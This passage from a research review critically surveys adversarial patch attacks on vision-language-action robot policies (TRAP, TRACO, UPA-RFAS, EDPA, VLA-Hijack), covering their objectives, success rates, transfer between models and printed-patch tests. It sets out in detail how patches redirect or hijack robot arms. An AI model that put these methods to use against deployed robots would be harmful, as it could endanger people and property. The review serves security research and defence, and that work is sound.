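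The tablecloth's successes are surprising, because the simulated patches worked poorly when partly covered. With 10% of the patch covered, attacks on GraspVLA succeeded 8.6% of the time when the covered part was at the edge and never when it was at the centre. With a quarter covered, only attacks on InstructVLA still succeeded, at most 17.1% of the time. Perhaps the tablecloth is large enough that enough of its pattern stays visible between the objects, or perhaps the researchers optimised it with objects standing on it.

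### Following the robot off course

TRAP takes its target plans and movements from recordings of successful runs. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, point out that once a patch begins to work, the arm goes to places it never visited in the recordings, where the recorded movement may be wrong. A patch can therefore match the recordings very closely and still fail. For example, if the hand is 3 centimetres too far to the left, repeating the recorded movement makes it miss the object.

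Their method, TRACO, collects new targets as it goes:

1. Run the policy with the current patch and the user's instruction, and record the states that the robot reaches.
2. At selected states, remove the patch from the image, give the same policy the attacker's instruction and record what it would do from there.
3. Adjust the patch so that the policy produces that output with the patch in view and the user's instruction.
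4. Run the robot again and repeat, because the new patch will lead it to different states.

Imitation learning has a similar method, in which a teacher corrects the robot in situations its own actions have led to. Here the policy acts as its own teacher, so the method depends on the policy being able to recover from the states the attack produces.

The choice of states in step 2 matters because one patch has to work at every moment of the task. Improving a failed grasp is more useful than perfecting the movement after it, but a change that improves the grasp may also spoil the approach. Ye and colleagues compare the gripper's position with a successful run of the attacker's task at a series of checkpoints. They find the last checkpoint before the two paths separate, and minimise

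L = ½ (F² + P²)

where F is the mismatch at that checkpoint and P is the average mismatch at the earlier ones. Squaring gives more weight to whichever is worse. If F is 0.4 and P is 0.1, a small reduction in F lowers the total four times as much as an equal reduction in P.

In LIBERO, the researchers compared TRACO with an older method that matches fixed, recorded movements, using five policies. The table gives the attack success rates for patches on new object arrangements. Random-noise patches scored zero on all five policies.

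| Policy | Older method | TRACO |
|---|---|---|
| PI (modelled on π0) | 54.0% | 67.2% |
| GR00T | 39.6% | 48.0% |
| LangForce | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| FAST | 45.2% | 51.6% |
| OFT | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Average | 46.2% | 50.6% |

The gain is modest and uneven, and OFT, which follows the design of OpenVLA-OFT, became slightly harder to redirect. TRACO's strongest results are for a different attack, in which software faintly changes every pixel of the image. That attack's average on new arrangements rose from 43.2% to 75.9%. Nobody can print these pixel changes on paper, so the patch results are the relevant ones for a physical attack.

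### A toy bee and a watch

For the physical test, Ye and colleagues used a GR00T policy adapted to the SO-101, a small, inexpensive arm. The policy came from StarVLA, an open framework that combines a GR00T-style action module with a different vision-language model, rather than from Nvidia's own release. The user's task was to pick up a toy bee, and the attacker's was to pick up a watch. As in TRAP, the researchers modelled perspective and colours, but they fitted a polynomial to a colour chart photographed by the robot's own camera. They attached the printed patches at the same place on a wall.

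Each condition had 15 trials. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials when told to pick up the bee, and the watch in 14 (93.3%) when told to pick up the watch. It could therefore do both tasks, and it didn't take the watch unless told to. With TRACO's patch in view, the robot took the watch in eight trials when told to pick up the bee. With the older method's patch, it did so in four, but 15 trials per condition are too few to establish that TRACO is better.

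There was no control patch on the wall. Judging by the zeros in LIBERO, a grey or noisy square would probably not have sent the arm to the watch very often, but it could have done so occasionally in a scene with two obvious things to pick up.

| Patch for a GR00T policy | LIBERO, arrangements used in optimisation | LIBERO, new arrangements | SO-101, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 36.0% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
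| TRACO | 50.8% | 48.0% | 53.3% |

TRACO's printed patch seems to have worked at least as well as its simulated ones. But these rows compare different patches, used against two policies that share a design but have different weights, trained for different arms. The LIBERO figures average five pairs of tasks, in which the robot has to pick up an object and put it somewhere, whereas the SO-101 only had to pick one up. Some pairs may have been much easier to redirect than others, and the SO-101 test used only one, the bee and the watch. Each simulated percentage rests on 250 attempts and each printed one on 15. Eight successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 79%, so the printed patch could have been considerably weaker or stronger than the simulated ones.

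To measure how much printing weakened the patch, the researchers would have to paste the finished patch into the SO-101's camera images, run the bee task, and then repeat it with the printed sheet in the same position.

### An attacker who sees only the beginning

In both TRAP and TRACO, the attacker can collect complete runs of the policy. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (June 2026), Xiaofei Wang and colleagues limit the attacker to the opening frames of an attempt, and the patch has to work for the rest of that attempt. Their attack is untargeted.

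The researchers place the patch over the area where the policy's attention weights are highest. These internal weights indicate which parts of the image the policy is using for each word of the instruction. The optimisation then shifts the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from the object they refer to, and also pushes the hand in whichever direction would bend its path most sharply. They call the attacker's access "gray-box", but the method needs the policy's attention and follows gradients through it, so it is much closer to a white-box attack than to a black-box one.

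The new attack, optimised on 30 frames (about five seconds at OpenVLA's usual speed), caused an average failure rate of 81.0% on LIBERO, ranging from 72.8% on the Goal suite to 90.7% on Object. UADA, optimised on the same frames for the same number of steps, averaged 58.9%. With only ten frames, the new attack's average fell to 58.7%.

These rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones. With ten frames, the failure rate under UADA on the Long suite was 12.0%, but OpenVLA's published results imply that the policy fails 46.3% of Long attempts without a patch. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues may have left out attempts that fail without a patch, or used a more reliable copy of the policy.

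For the physical test they ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm with an overhead camera, and mounted a printed patch 18 centimetres square on a rigid support, roughly facing the camera. Each of two tasks had 50 trials with the patch and 50 without:

| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch | Otherwise successful attempts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% | 83% |
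| Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% | 86% |

The last column uses the same correction as for the UR10e, where the corresponding figure can't be calculated. The results are strong evidence that something in the scene stopped the robot, because the trials without a patch show how often it failed anyway. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the printed colours, because there was no control patch, and a rigid board with any pattern could disturb a policy by standing in the workspace. The board also faced the camera, which avoided most of the perspective distortion that TRAP had to model.

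In simulation, blurring the images barely weakened the attack, with an average failure rate of 80.2%. The pattern probably doesn't rely on very fine detail, which would help it work through a real camera lens.

### Simulated images or photographs

A printed test measures transfer from simulation only if the attacker optimised the patch on simulated images. If the attacker used photographs of the same table, the optimisation images closely resemble those in the test, so success shows mainly that the patch still works once printed. None of the three papers states which images were used to optimise its printed patch.

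*TRAP* describes the smaller patch's setting as "simulation-aligned", which could mean that the patch was optimised on simulated images or on photographs. Photographs seem more likely, because the paper says the patch acquired the texture of the green knife, which suggests that the knife was in the optimisation images. The simulated object pairs it lists include a carrot but no knife. TRACO needs repeated robot runs with a changing patch, and the same images without the patch, so software must have inserted it during optimisation. Ye and colleagues could have done this in a simulator or in the SO-101's live camera images. The attack on the ROKAE arm starts from the opening frames of an attempt, which may well have been recorded on the arm itself.

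The UR10e patch probably came from the real images in BridgeData V2. The only printed patch so far that definitely came from simulated experiments is the one Li and colleagues tested on π0-fast, and its effect may have been very small. The stronger results from printed patches can't be counted as successful transfers from simulation.

### Other wordings and related models

TRAP's patches are also tied to the wording of the instruction. *TRAP* reports a test on the tasks where the attack had worked best, and Ye and colleagues ran a similar one on InstructVLA, with these attack success rates:

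| Patch and policy | Original wording | Paraphrase | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP on MolmoAct | 72.0% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| TRAP on InstructVLA | 67.4% | 15.7% | 27.9% |
| TRAP on InstructVLA, Ye and colleagues | 64.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| TRAP with TRACO on InstructVLA, Ye and colleagues | 72.8% | 19.6% | 16.4% |

Most of the attacks on InstructVLA failed when the instruction was "grasp and lift the orange" instead of "pick orange". A few of the rewordings in the TRAP test, such as "place the orange", also change the meaning, which may explain part of the drop in success. Optimising one patch for several instructions didn't solve the problem. When the instructions named objects in the scene, these patches produced the attacker's behaviour in 25.0% of attempts on InstructVLA, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 0.7% on MolmoAct.

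Changing the model lowers success rates even further. Ye and colleagues took patches optimised on InstructVLA and tested them on a variant that receives the arm's joint positions and generates no plan. Success fell from 64.0% to 9.6% for TRAP and from 72.8% to 12.0% for TRACO. On new arrangements, TRAP succeeded 7.2% of the time and TRACO 8.0%. The arm's path was on average closer to the user's task than to the attacker's, so the patches had lost most of their influence over it.

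The 12% limit applies to that pair of models. In its own tests, *TRAP* reports a fall from 33.1% to 9.2% between two variants of InstructVLA, and from 48.1% to 18.4% between a retrained MolmoAct and the original. It calls this great transferability, which overstates the result, since random noise alone reached 3.4% on InstructVLA. Untargeted patches transferred better between closely related models, as those of Wang and colleagues did on the retrained copies of OpenVLA. Targeted patches are harder to transfer because they have to produce a whole sequence of correct movements on the new model, not just an error that the policy can't recover from.

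## One patch for several policies: UPA-RFAS and transfer from OpenVLA

TRAP and TRACO need the victim policy's weights, and their patches lost most of their effect even on models closely related to the one they were made for. Lu and colleagues designed UPA-RFAS (Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics) for an attacker without those weights and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. In this untargeted attack, the attacker optimises one patch on OpenVLA and uses it unchanged against other policies.

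UPA-RFAS targets a VLA's features, the lists of numbers that its vision encoder and projector pass to the language model. Different policies may compute similar features even if they produce movements differently, so a patch that corrupts these features might cause failures regardless of how later stages use them.

### EDPA, an attack on the encoders alone

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, had already attacked the features directly. Their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), posted in October 2025, needs the policy's image and text encoders but not the rest of the language model. It maximises two scores. The first rises as the features of each image square become less like those of the same square without the patch. The second is the average, over all pairs of an image square i and an instruction word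 j, of

|cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ)|

Here pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the square's features without and with the patch, and wⱼ stands for the word. A cosine near 0 means the square and the word are unrelated. If the square showing a bowl has a cosine of 0.30 with the word "bowl" and the patch lowers it to 0.10, that pair contributes 0.20.

"Model-agnostic" means that the method can be applied to any VLA whose encoders are available, which is different from one patch working on all of them. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues optimised a new patch for every victim. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the wrist, and each camera got its own patch. A further test used only the public base model of each victim as the surrogate, which is closer to what an outsider could do. The average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites were:

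| Patch | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| EDPA, made on the base model | 75.1% | 29.8% | 23.9% |
| EDPA, made on the victim's encoders | 100% | 64.8% | 46.1% |

The transferred patches beat random-noise patches by 28 percentage points on OpenVLA and 15 on OpenVLA-OFT, but by less than five on π0. Xu and colleagues report a 9.3-point increase on π0 because they compare against no patch, and a random-noise patch would produce about half of that increase.

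Noise also added 21 points to OpenVLA's failures here, compared with less than five in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches sometimes cover important objects, while Wang and colleagues chose positions that avoided this. A control patch is therefore informative only for the positions and cameras it was tested with.

### How UPA-RFAS builds its patch

UPA-RFAS also starts with the features. Lu and colleagues use two terms to push them away from their clean values. The first, L₁, adds up the absolute differences between the features with and without the patch, so it rewards a large change in any direction. The second is a contrastive loss:

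L_con = − average over i of log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ)/τ) ]

zᵢ stands for the features of clean image i, z̃ᵢ for those of the same image with the patch, and sim is cosine similarity. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The fraction is large when a patched image still resembles its own clean version more than the other patched images do. Take two images and τ = 1. If a clean image has a similarity of 0.9 with its own patched version and 0.5 with the other one, the fraction is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. If the patch lowers the first similarity to 0.2, the fraction falls to 0.43 and the loss rises to 0.85. Because cosine similarity ignores length, this term controls the direction of the change and L₁ controls its size.

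The next step hardens the surrogate. Research on image classifiers has found that attacks transfer better from surrogates trained to resist them, but retraining a large VLA in this way would be very expensive. Lu and colleagues imitate the effect by changing the images instead. For each image, an inner search finds a change too faint to see that cancels as much of the patch's effect as possible. An outer search then improves the patch with that change in place:

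δ* = arg max over δ of E [ J(x + σ*, δ) ], where σ* = arg min over σ of J(x + σ, δ)

In a made-up example, patch A scores 10 on the untouched images but only 3 after the faint change, while patch B scores 8 and then 7. The search selects B, which presumably relies on features that are harder to cancel and more likely to exist in other models. Optimisation uses the faint changes, but the finished attack is the patch alone.

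The outer search includes two more terms, one of which draws the model's attention to the patch. This term converts each word's attention weights over the image squares into shares that add up to 100%. It then selects the words that already attend most strongly to the image and rewards any increase in the patch's share. If the patch's share for "bowl" rises from 5% to 40%, the rest of the image loses 35 percentage points, some of them probably from the bowl. The term also includes a margin that requires the patch to gain more than any other part of the image.

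The last term creates a mismatch between the image and the instruction. It averages the features of the squares that the patch covers, then pulls this average towards the representations of common phrases such as "pick up", "open" and "left", and away from the representation of the current instruction. Lu and colleagues chose these phrases because they expect different VLAs to represent basic actions and directions in similar ways.

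### What the bound on the feature shift guarantees

Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect transfer. They assume that one matrix A converts the surrogate's features into the victim's, apart from a remainder e:

f_victim(x) = f_surrogate(x) A + e(x)

Let Δz be the change that the patch causes in the surrogate's features, Δg the change in the victim's, and Δe the change in the remainder, with a length of at most ε. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image gives

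Δg = Δz A + Δe

The second term can cancel at most a length of ε from the first, so ‖Δg‖ ≥ ‖Δz A‖ − ε. How much a matrix stretches or shrinks a change depends on the direction of the change. The smallest factor over all directions is its smallest singular value, σ_min. Therefore

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min ‖Δz‖ − ε

Suppose each model has only two features, the patch shifts the surrogate's features by a length of 10, and ε is 2. If A multiplies the first feature by 0.9 and the second by 0.5, then σ_min is 0.5 and the victim's features must shift by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, whatever the direction of the surrogate's shift. If A instead multiplies the second feature by 0.05, the bound becomes 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5, which guarantees nothing because a length is never negative. The patch may still transfer. If the whole shift is in the first feature, the victim's features move by at least 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.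 But if it is all in the second, A reduces it to 0.5, and the remainder, which can be as large as 2, can cancel it completely.

The proof is sound, but whether it applies to real policies depends on σ_min and ε, which Lu and colleagues don't report. They do report that a linear fit from the surrogate's features to the target's explains about 65% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions along which two sets of features vary together, also gives correlations close to 1 for the best-matched directions.

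High top correlations don't determine σ_min, which depends on the worst-matched direction. Two models could match perfectly in 50 directions and not at all in thousands of others, and σ_min would be zero. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models share a "low-dimensional subspace", which suggests that many directions are not shared. The unexplained 35% of the variance doesn't determine ε either, because it measures the fit across a set of images, while ε limits how much the remainder changes when a patch is added to one image. An optimised patch looks unlike most things in ordinary images, so the fit may be worse for it.

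The bound guarantees nothing for π0. It assumes that both models use feature vectors of the same length, but OpenVLA's language model receives 4,096 numbers per image square and π0's receives 2,048. A matrix that maps 4,096 numbers to 2,048 must send some directions to zero, so a shift in OpenVLA's features may correspond to no shift in π0's.

One could restrict the bound to the directions that the models share, but the attack would then have to keep its shift within those directions. The contrastive loss is supposed to encourage this, but Lu and colleagues do not measure whether it does. Even a guaranteed shift in the features would not guarantee that the task fails, because the language model might make little use of the features that moved. The argument is therefore a reason to try the attack, but the evidence for transfer has to come from the experiments.

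### Strong transfer to OpenVLA's descendants, little to π0

Lu and colleagues used the same two surrogates as Wang and colleagues. The first is the copy of OpenVLA retrained on LIBERO's Long suite, and the second is the general OpenVLA model, used with BridgeData V2 images. The results for the second surrogate are called "physical", but they again come from the LIBERO simulator.

The victims were OpenVLA-OFT, OpenVLA-OFT-w and π0. OpenVLA-OFT was tested as four copies, each retrained on one suite, while OpenVLA-OFT-w is a single model trained on all four suites. Each average success rate below comes from 400 attempts. The last column gives the share of otherwise successful attempts that the patch caused to fail, calculated as for the UR10e.

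| Victim | Surrogate's images | No patch | Best earlier attack | UPA-RFAS | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT-w | LIBERO | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 94% |
| OpenVLA-OFT-w | BridgeData V2 | 98.25% | 65.00% | 40.25% | 59% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% | 55% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | BridgeData V2 | 97.00% | 84.50% | 61.50% | 37% |
| π0 | LIBERO | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% | 7% |
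| π0 | BridgeData V2 | 92.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% | 9% |

UPA-RFAS transfers well to the OpenVLA-OFT models, and much better than earlier attacks, even though these policies produce commands differently from OpenVLA. On OpenVLA itself, the attacks performed almost equally well. UPA-RFAS reduced the success rate to 0.5% with one surrogate and 2.75% with the other, while one of the UADA patches reduced it to 0%. An attacker who chose a patch by its white-box result would therefore have chosen the UADA patch, which transferred less well.

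Success rates for the separate copies averaged 43.5% but differed widely between suites. On the Long suite, UPA-RFAS cut success to 3%, but several older patches lowered it just as much, probably because their surrogate had been trained on the same tasks. On the other three suites, success averaged 57% under UPA-RFAS, compared with about 80% under the UADA patches.

It is harder to explain why the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT-w was so much more vulnerable than the separate copies. Its training included the Long suite, so it may have more in common with the surrogate from that suite. But it was also more vulnerable to the patch made from BridgeData V2 images, and this explanation doesn't apply to that patch.

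The attack barely worked on π0. The drops of 6 and 8.5 points are somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but Lu and colleagues report random-noise results only for OpenVLA, not for π0 or the OpenVLA-OFT models, and the average is identical to the one Wang and colleagues had published. In the EDPA tests, random noise caused drops of almost 5 points on π0 and 11.5 on OpenVLA-OFT. Controls from another experiment are only a rough guide, but they suggest that most of the effect on OpenVLA-OFT came from the optimised pattern and that much of the effect on π0 may not have come from it. Lu and colleagues nevertheless present the π0 results as evidence of superior transferability, which is true only in comparison with other patches that hardly transferred.

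Two other groups have since tested UPA-RFAS on π0. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, ran it in its original form, as a pasted patch, and included random patches. Their success rates, again from 400 attempts each, were:

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.75% | 94.00% |
| Random | 72.50% | 86.50% |
| UPA-RFAS | 63.25% | 83.50% |
| EDPA | 49.25% | 68.25% |

UPA-RFAS lowered π0's success by 26.5 points, far more than in the original paper, but random patches alone lowered it by 17. On π0.5, its three-point advantage over the random patches could easily be due to chance. The comparison may be slightly unfair to UPA-RFAS, because *RefCloth* lists a single patch for it but several for the random control and for EDPA. Patches in both camera views would probably do more harm than a patch in one.

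The second rerun suggests that the distance between OpenVLA and π0 is only part of the problem. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) optimised UPA-RFAS on the Spatial suite, apparently with a separate patch for each model. OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero in all four suites. π0's fell from 95% to 53% in Spatial, but only from 93% to 85% in Goal, and not at all in Object. EDPA patches made on π0's own base model had also done little better than noise. So π0 seems to resist this kind of patch even when the surrogate is closely related to it.

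A second camera is one possible reason. Liu, Li and colleagues covered the table with an adversarial cloth in simulation and varied which of π0.5's camera views included it. The policy completed 88% of attempts when the pattern appeared only in the main view, 75% when it appeared only in the wrist view, and 34% when it appeared in both. Lu and colleagues do not say whether their patch appeared in π0's wrist view. If it didn't, π0 had one clean image throughout each attempt.

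The size of the patch matters too. When *RefCloth* applied the UPA-RFAS objective to the cloth, with an OpenVLA-OFT model as the surrogate, π0's success rate fell to 25.25%, compared with 56% for random patterns. The features of the OpenVLA family and π0 are evidently similar enough for some attacks to transfer, and patches rendered into the scene have since been much more effective against π0 than UPA-RFAS was.

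### Which parts of the attack matter

Lu and colleagues removed the components one at a time and tested the resulting patches on OpenVLA-OFT, using the surrogate with BridgeData V2 images. A higher task success rate means a weaker attack.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 61.50% |
| Without hardening the surrogate | 62.25% |
| Without the attention term | 62.50% |
| Without the image–instruction mismatch | 63.50% |
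| Without L₁ | 64.00% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 70.75% |
| Without either feature term | 85.75% |

Nearly all of the attack's effect comes from pushing the features away from their clean values. Without the two feature terms, the attack was no better than the best earlier one, which left the success rate at 84.5%. The other three components, which account for most of the method's complexity, changed the result by two points or less. With 400 attempts per version, two success rates near 60% can differ by six or seven points by chance alone, so the test gives no good evidence that any of the three helps. Lu and colleagues call the hardening step essential for strong transfer, but removing it weakened the attack by less than one point. The best of the five strengths they tried for the faint changes lowered the success rate to 58%, a difference still small enough to be due to chance.

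The attention term may be redundant, because corrupting the features seems to draw attention to the patch anyway. Xu and colleagues found that under EDPA, which has no such term, most of OpenVLA's attention still moved to the patch.

The bound in the mathematical argument concerns the size of the surrogate's shift, which L₁ is meant to increase, but removing L₁ in the ablation made a difference of only 2.5 points. Removing the contrastive loss, which controls the shift's direction, weakened the attack by more than nine. This is what one would expect if the models share some directions and not others. In that case, a bound based on the worst direction explains little about why the patch transfers.

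Oddly, when Lu and colleagues tried the mismatch term with only action phrases, then with only direction phrases, task success rose to 71.25% and 75%, making both attacks weaker than the one with no mismatch term. Perhaps a poor choice of phrases pulls the patch in an unhelpful direction. Patches may also vary considerably between optimisation runs, and each version appears to have been a single patch. For comparison, when Liu, Li and colleagues optimised their cloth from four random starting points, its effect on π0.5 had a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

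Lu and colleagues believe their patch transfers because it disturbs general features, whereas UADA's gripper-like patches work by imitating the robot. Their patch does look less like a gripper to people. But Wang, Xu and Li compared the features at each point in the image with those of the robot, and found that UPA-RFAS, like UADA, created a false robot-like region where the patch was.

### The effect of patch size

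The patches in these tests were 50 pixels wide. With the same surrogate and victim as in the ablation, Lu and colleagues varied the area:

| Share of the image | Approximate width | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 39 pixels | 79% | 86% | 88% | 66% | 79.75% |
| 5% | 50 pixels | 69% | 74% | 76% | 27% | 61.50% |
| 7% | 59 pixels | 28% | 78% | 35% | 15% | 39.00% |
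| 10% | 71 pixels | 41% | 6% | 35% | 1% | 20.75% |

The average success rate falls by almost 60 points from the first row to the last, while the patch less than doubles in width. If the image covers 80 centimetres of table, the two patches would be roughly 14 and 25 centimetres wide. Using a slightly larger sheet helps an attacker more than any of the three extra components did. The trend is less regular within the suites. Success on Spatial rose again at the largest size, and success on Object barely changed until it fell sharply.

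The experiment had no control patch at each size, so some of the increase could be unrelated to the optimised pattern. Xu and colleagues also found that larger patches caused more failures on all three policies they attacked.

### Three tasks on a real robot

The physical evidence for UPA-RFAS is one paragraph in the supplement, together with a figure and videos. Lu and colleagues tested three tasks (grasping, placement and manipulation), repeated three times, and the robot failed every attempt. They describe the test as qualitative and as a black-box attack. They also report that the patch worked in three positions.

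If three repetitions of three tasks means nine attempts, nine failures are enough to show that something was wrong. A robot that normally succeeds half the time would have a 1 in 512 chance of failing all nine. But nine failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 34% under attack.

The supplement does not name the victim policy, so it is unclear how similar the victim is to the surrogate. Nine failures would be remarkable if the victim were π0, which still completed at least 83.5% of attempts in the simulator, but not if it were a retrained copy of OpenVLA. The figure shows the robot performing the tasks without the patch, but there is no count of those attempts and no mention of a control patch. The paper's abstract cites "physical executions" among the evidence that the attack transfers consistently across models, but this test cannot support that claim.

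Wang, Xu and Li tested OpenVLA on a WidowX arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in five of 20 with a patch from UPA, the older attack by Wang and colleagues, which is unrelated to UPA-RFAS despite its name. Because the test included runs without a patch, the patch's effect can be estimated. It spoiled about 74% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. This test had no control patch either, but we know which policy was tested and how reliable it normally is.

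Lu and colleagues end their supplement with reasons why physical transfer is harder. They argue that real scenes have more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion, so the patch has to work across more varied images. They add that errors in the visual features quickly ruin a simulated attempt, whereas a real robot can compensate for some bad commands through path smoothing and the arm's mechanical redundancy.

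They tested none of these reasons separately. The comparison between the two surrogates is indirect evidence for the first group, because the patches from real images were weaker on both OpenVLA-OFT victims. But clutter, blur and perspective all changed at once, and so did the surrogate's training. On π0, the patch from real images was about as strong or slightly stronger. Smoothing and mechanical redundancy can't explain the weaker "physical" results in the table, since both sets of patches were tested on the same simulated arm. They could matter on the real robot, but the robot failed every attempt, so that test shows no loss of effect.

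## Transfer between robot bodies: VLA-Hijack and the robot's view of its own arm

Lu and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS on several policies, but in LIBERO all of them control the same simulated Franka Panda arm. An attacker may have recordings of one arm while the workplace uses another, so it matters whether a patch made for one arm works on a different one. That depends partly on what the patch exploits. Some of the patches that Wang and colleagues optimised look like robot arm joints, although the optimisation objectives score only the policy's commands.

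### Two explanations for patches that look like joints

Wang and colleagues suspect a training bias: policies often learn from a single robot and a few camera positions, so that robot's appearance becomes a strong cue, which the patch optimisation then finds. Lu and colleagues likewise treat the gripper-like textures as overfitting to one robot body and expect them to transfer badly. If they are right, a patch that imitates a Panda should have little effect on a policy that controls an arm of a different shape and colour.

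Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *VLA-Hijack* that all such policies must find their own arm in the image before they can plan a movement, and that the patches exploit this need. For example, a hand 10 centimetres to the left of a bowl must move right to reach it, but a policy that mistakes a patch to the right of the bowl for its hand will move left.

Both explanations could be true. Every policy might need to find its arm, yet recognise only the arm it was trained with. The same method would then work against every robot, but the attacker would need a new patch for each body.

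Policies may also need to see their own arm less than Fu and colleagues suggest. OpenVLA receives only an image and an instruction, but π0 also receives the arm's joint positions, which reveal where the arm is without a camera. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) trained a policy with its gripper masked out of the wrist camera's view. It performed as well as before on the original robot and also worked, without retraining, on another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand. With suitable training, a policy can evidently work without seeing its own hand in at least one camera view.

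### Showing the policy a second arm

Wang, Xu and Li tested the idea in LIBERO by adding a second, ordinary-looking arm with no optimised pattern to the scene. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's fell from 92% to 45%, even though π0 receives its own arm's joint positions. They didn't test an equally large object that wasn't a robot, so clutter may explain part of the drop.

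Fu and colleagues pasted in a picture of an arm instead of a patch. OpenVLA failed in 50.1% of attempts with the picture and 31.9% with random noise. For UniVLA and CronusVLA, the failure rate was less than four percentage points higher with the picture than with noise. Fu and colleagues conclude that arm features are a universal focal point for these policies, but the picture did substantially more harm than noise to only one of the three.

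Wang, Xu and Li also examined whether UADA works by disturbing the policy's view of the robot. They gave each image square a robot-likeness score, which is how they had found the false robot-like regions described earlier:

R = D_B − D_R

D_R is the distance from the square's features to features typical of the robot, and D_B is the distance to features typical of the background. A square with D_B = 40 and D_R = 15 scores 25, so it resembles the robot more than the background.

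They then optimised UADA with a penalty for changing the features at the real arm's position. As they increased the penalty, the attack weakened until it did about as much harm as random noise. A penalty on robot-like features away from the real arm had a similar effect.

These results suggest that the attack depends on disturbing how the policy sees the robot. But any strong restriction makes an attack harder, and Wang, Xu and Li didn't try a comparable penalty on other features, such as those of the target object. They ran this test only on OpenVLA, with white-box access. Their typical robot features came from the arm in LIBERO, so a high score means a square resembles that arm, not robots in general.

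### How VLA-Hijack works

VLA-Hijack tries to make the policy lose sight of its real arm and accept the patch as a replacement. The search minimises

L = L_suppress + λ L_inject

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The suppression term is

L_suppress = Σ Wᵢ cos(z′ᵢ, zᵢ) / Σ Wᵢ

Here zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the features of image square i without and with the patch. The weight Wᵢ is larger where the vision encoder's attention is high. Suppose an image has only two squares, one showing the arm with a weight of 4 and one showing bare table with a weight of 1. If the patch lowers the arm square's similarity from 1 to 0, the weighted average falls from 1 to 0.2. The same change in the table square lowers the average only to 0.8, so the search concentrates on the arm.

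The injection term alternates between words and pictures. In the word version, the search pulls the patch's features towards the representations of words such as "robot", "arm" and "claw". In the picture version, it uses the average features v of the real arm, which a segmentation model has cut out of clean images:

L_vis = 1 − average over patch squares j of cos(z′ⱼ, v)

This term reaches zero when the features of every patch square point in the same direction as the arm's. v describes the particular arm in the attacker's images, whereas the words describe robots in general. The finished patches show joints, metallic surfaces and grippers, which is less surprising than it was for UADA because this objective rewards resemblance to a robot arm.

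The suppression term has a weakness as a test of the theory. It follows the encoder's attention, and Fu and colleagues' attention maps highlight the target object as well as the arm. The patch may therefore hide both the bowl and the arm, so a failed task doesn't show which one the policy could no longer detect.

### Twelve victims with the same simulated arm

Fu and colleagues attacked OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, using four copies of each, one per LIBERO suite. UniVLA learns compact codes for actions from videos that include no robot commands. CronusVLA uses several successive images and outputs continuous movements. Fu and colleagues made one set of patches with LIBERO images and their main surrogate, the OpenVLA copy for the Spatial suite. They made a second set with BridgeData V2 images and the general OpenVLA model. The table gives average failure rates, each from 2,000 attempts.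 For patches made with LIBERO images, the OpenVLA column includes the surrogate itself.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Picture of an arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| UADA, LIBERO images | 97.2% | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| UADA, BridgeData V2 images | 35.9% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| VLA-Hijack, LIBERO images | 99.9% | 73.6% | 21.1% |
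| VLA-Hijack, BridgeData V2 images | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% |

VLA-Hijack transferred to UniVLA far better than the older attacks did, except on UniVLA's Goal copy. That copy failed in 25.2% and 17.8% of attempts, while the other three all failed in more than 80%. CronusVLA was much more resistant, and none of its copies failed in more than 25.2% of attempts, even when Fu and colleagues used UniVLA copies as surrogates.

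Fu and colleagues don't explain how CronusVLA could resist the attack if all policies depend on finding their arm in the image. Some of the transfer to UniVLA may come from shared ancestry. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports successful attacks on OpenVLA and UniVLA using patches made on the public vision-language model from which both policies descend.

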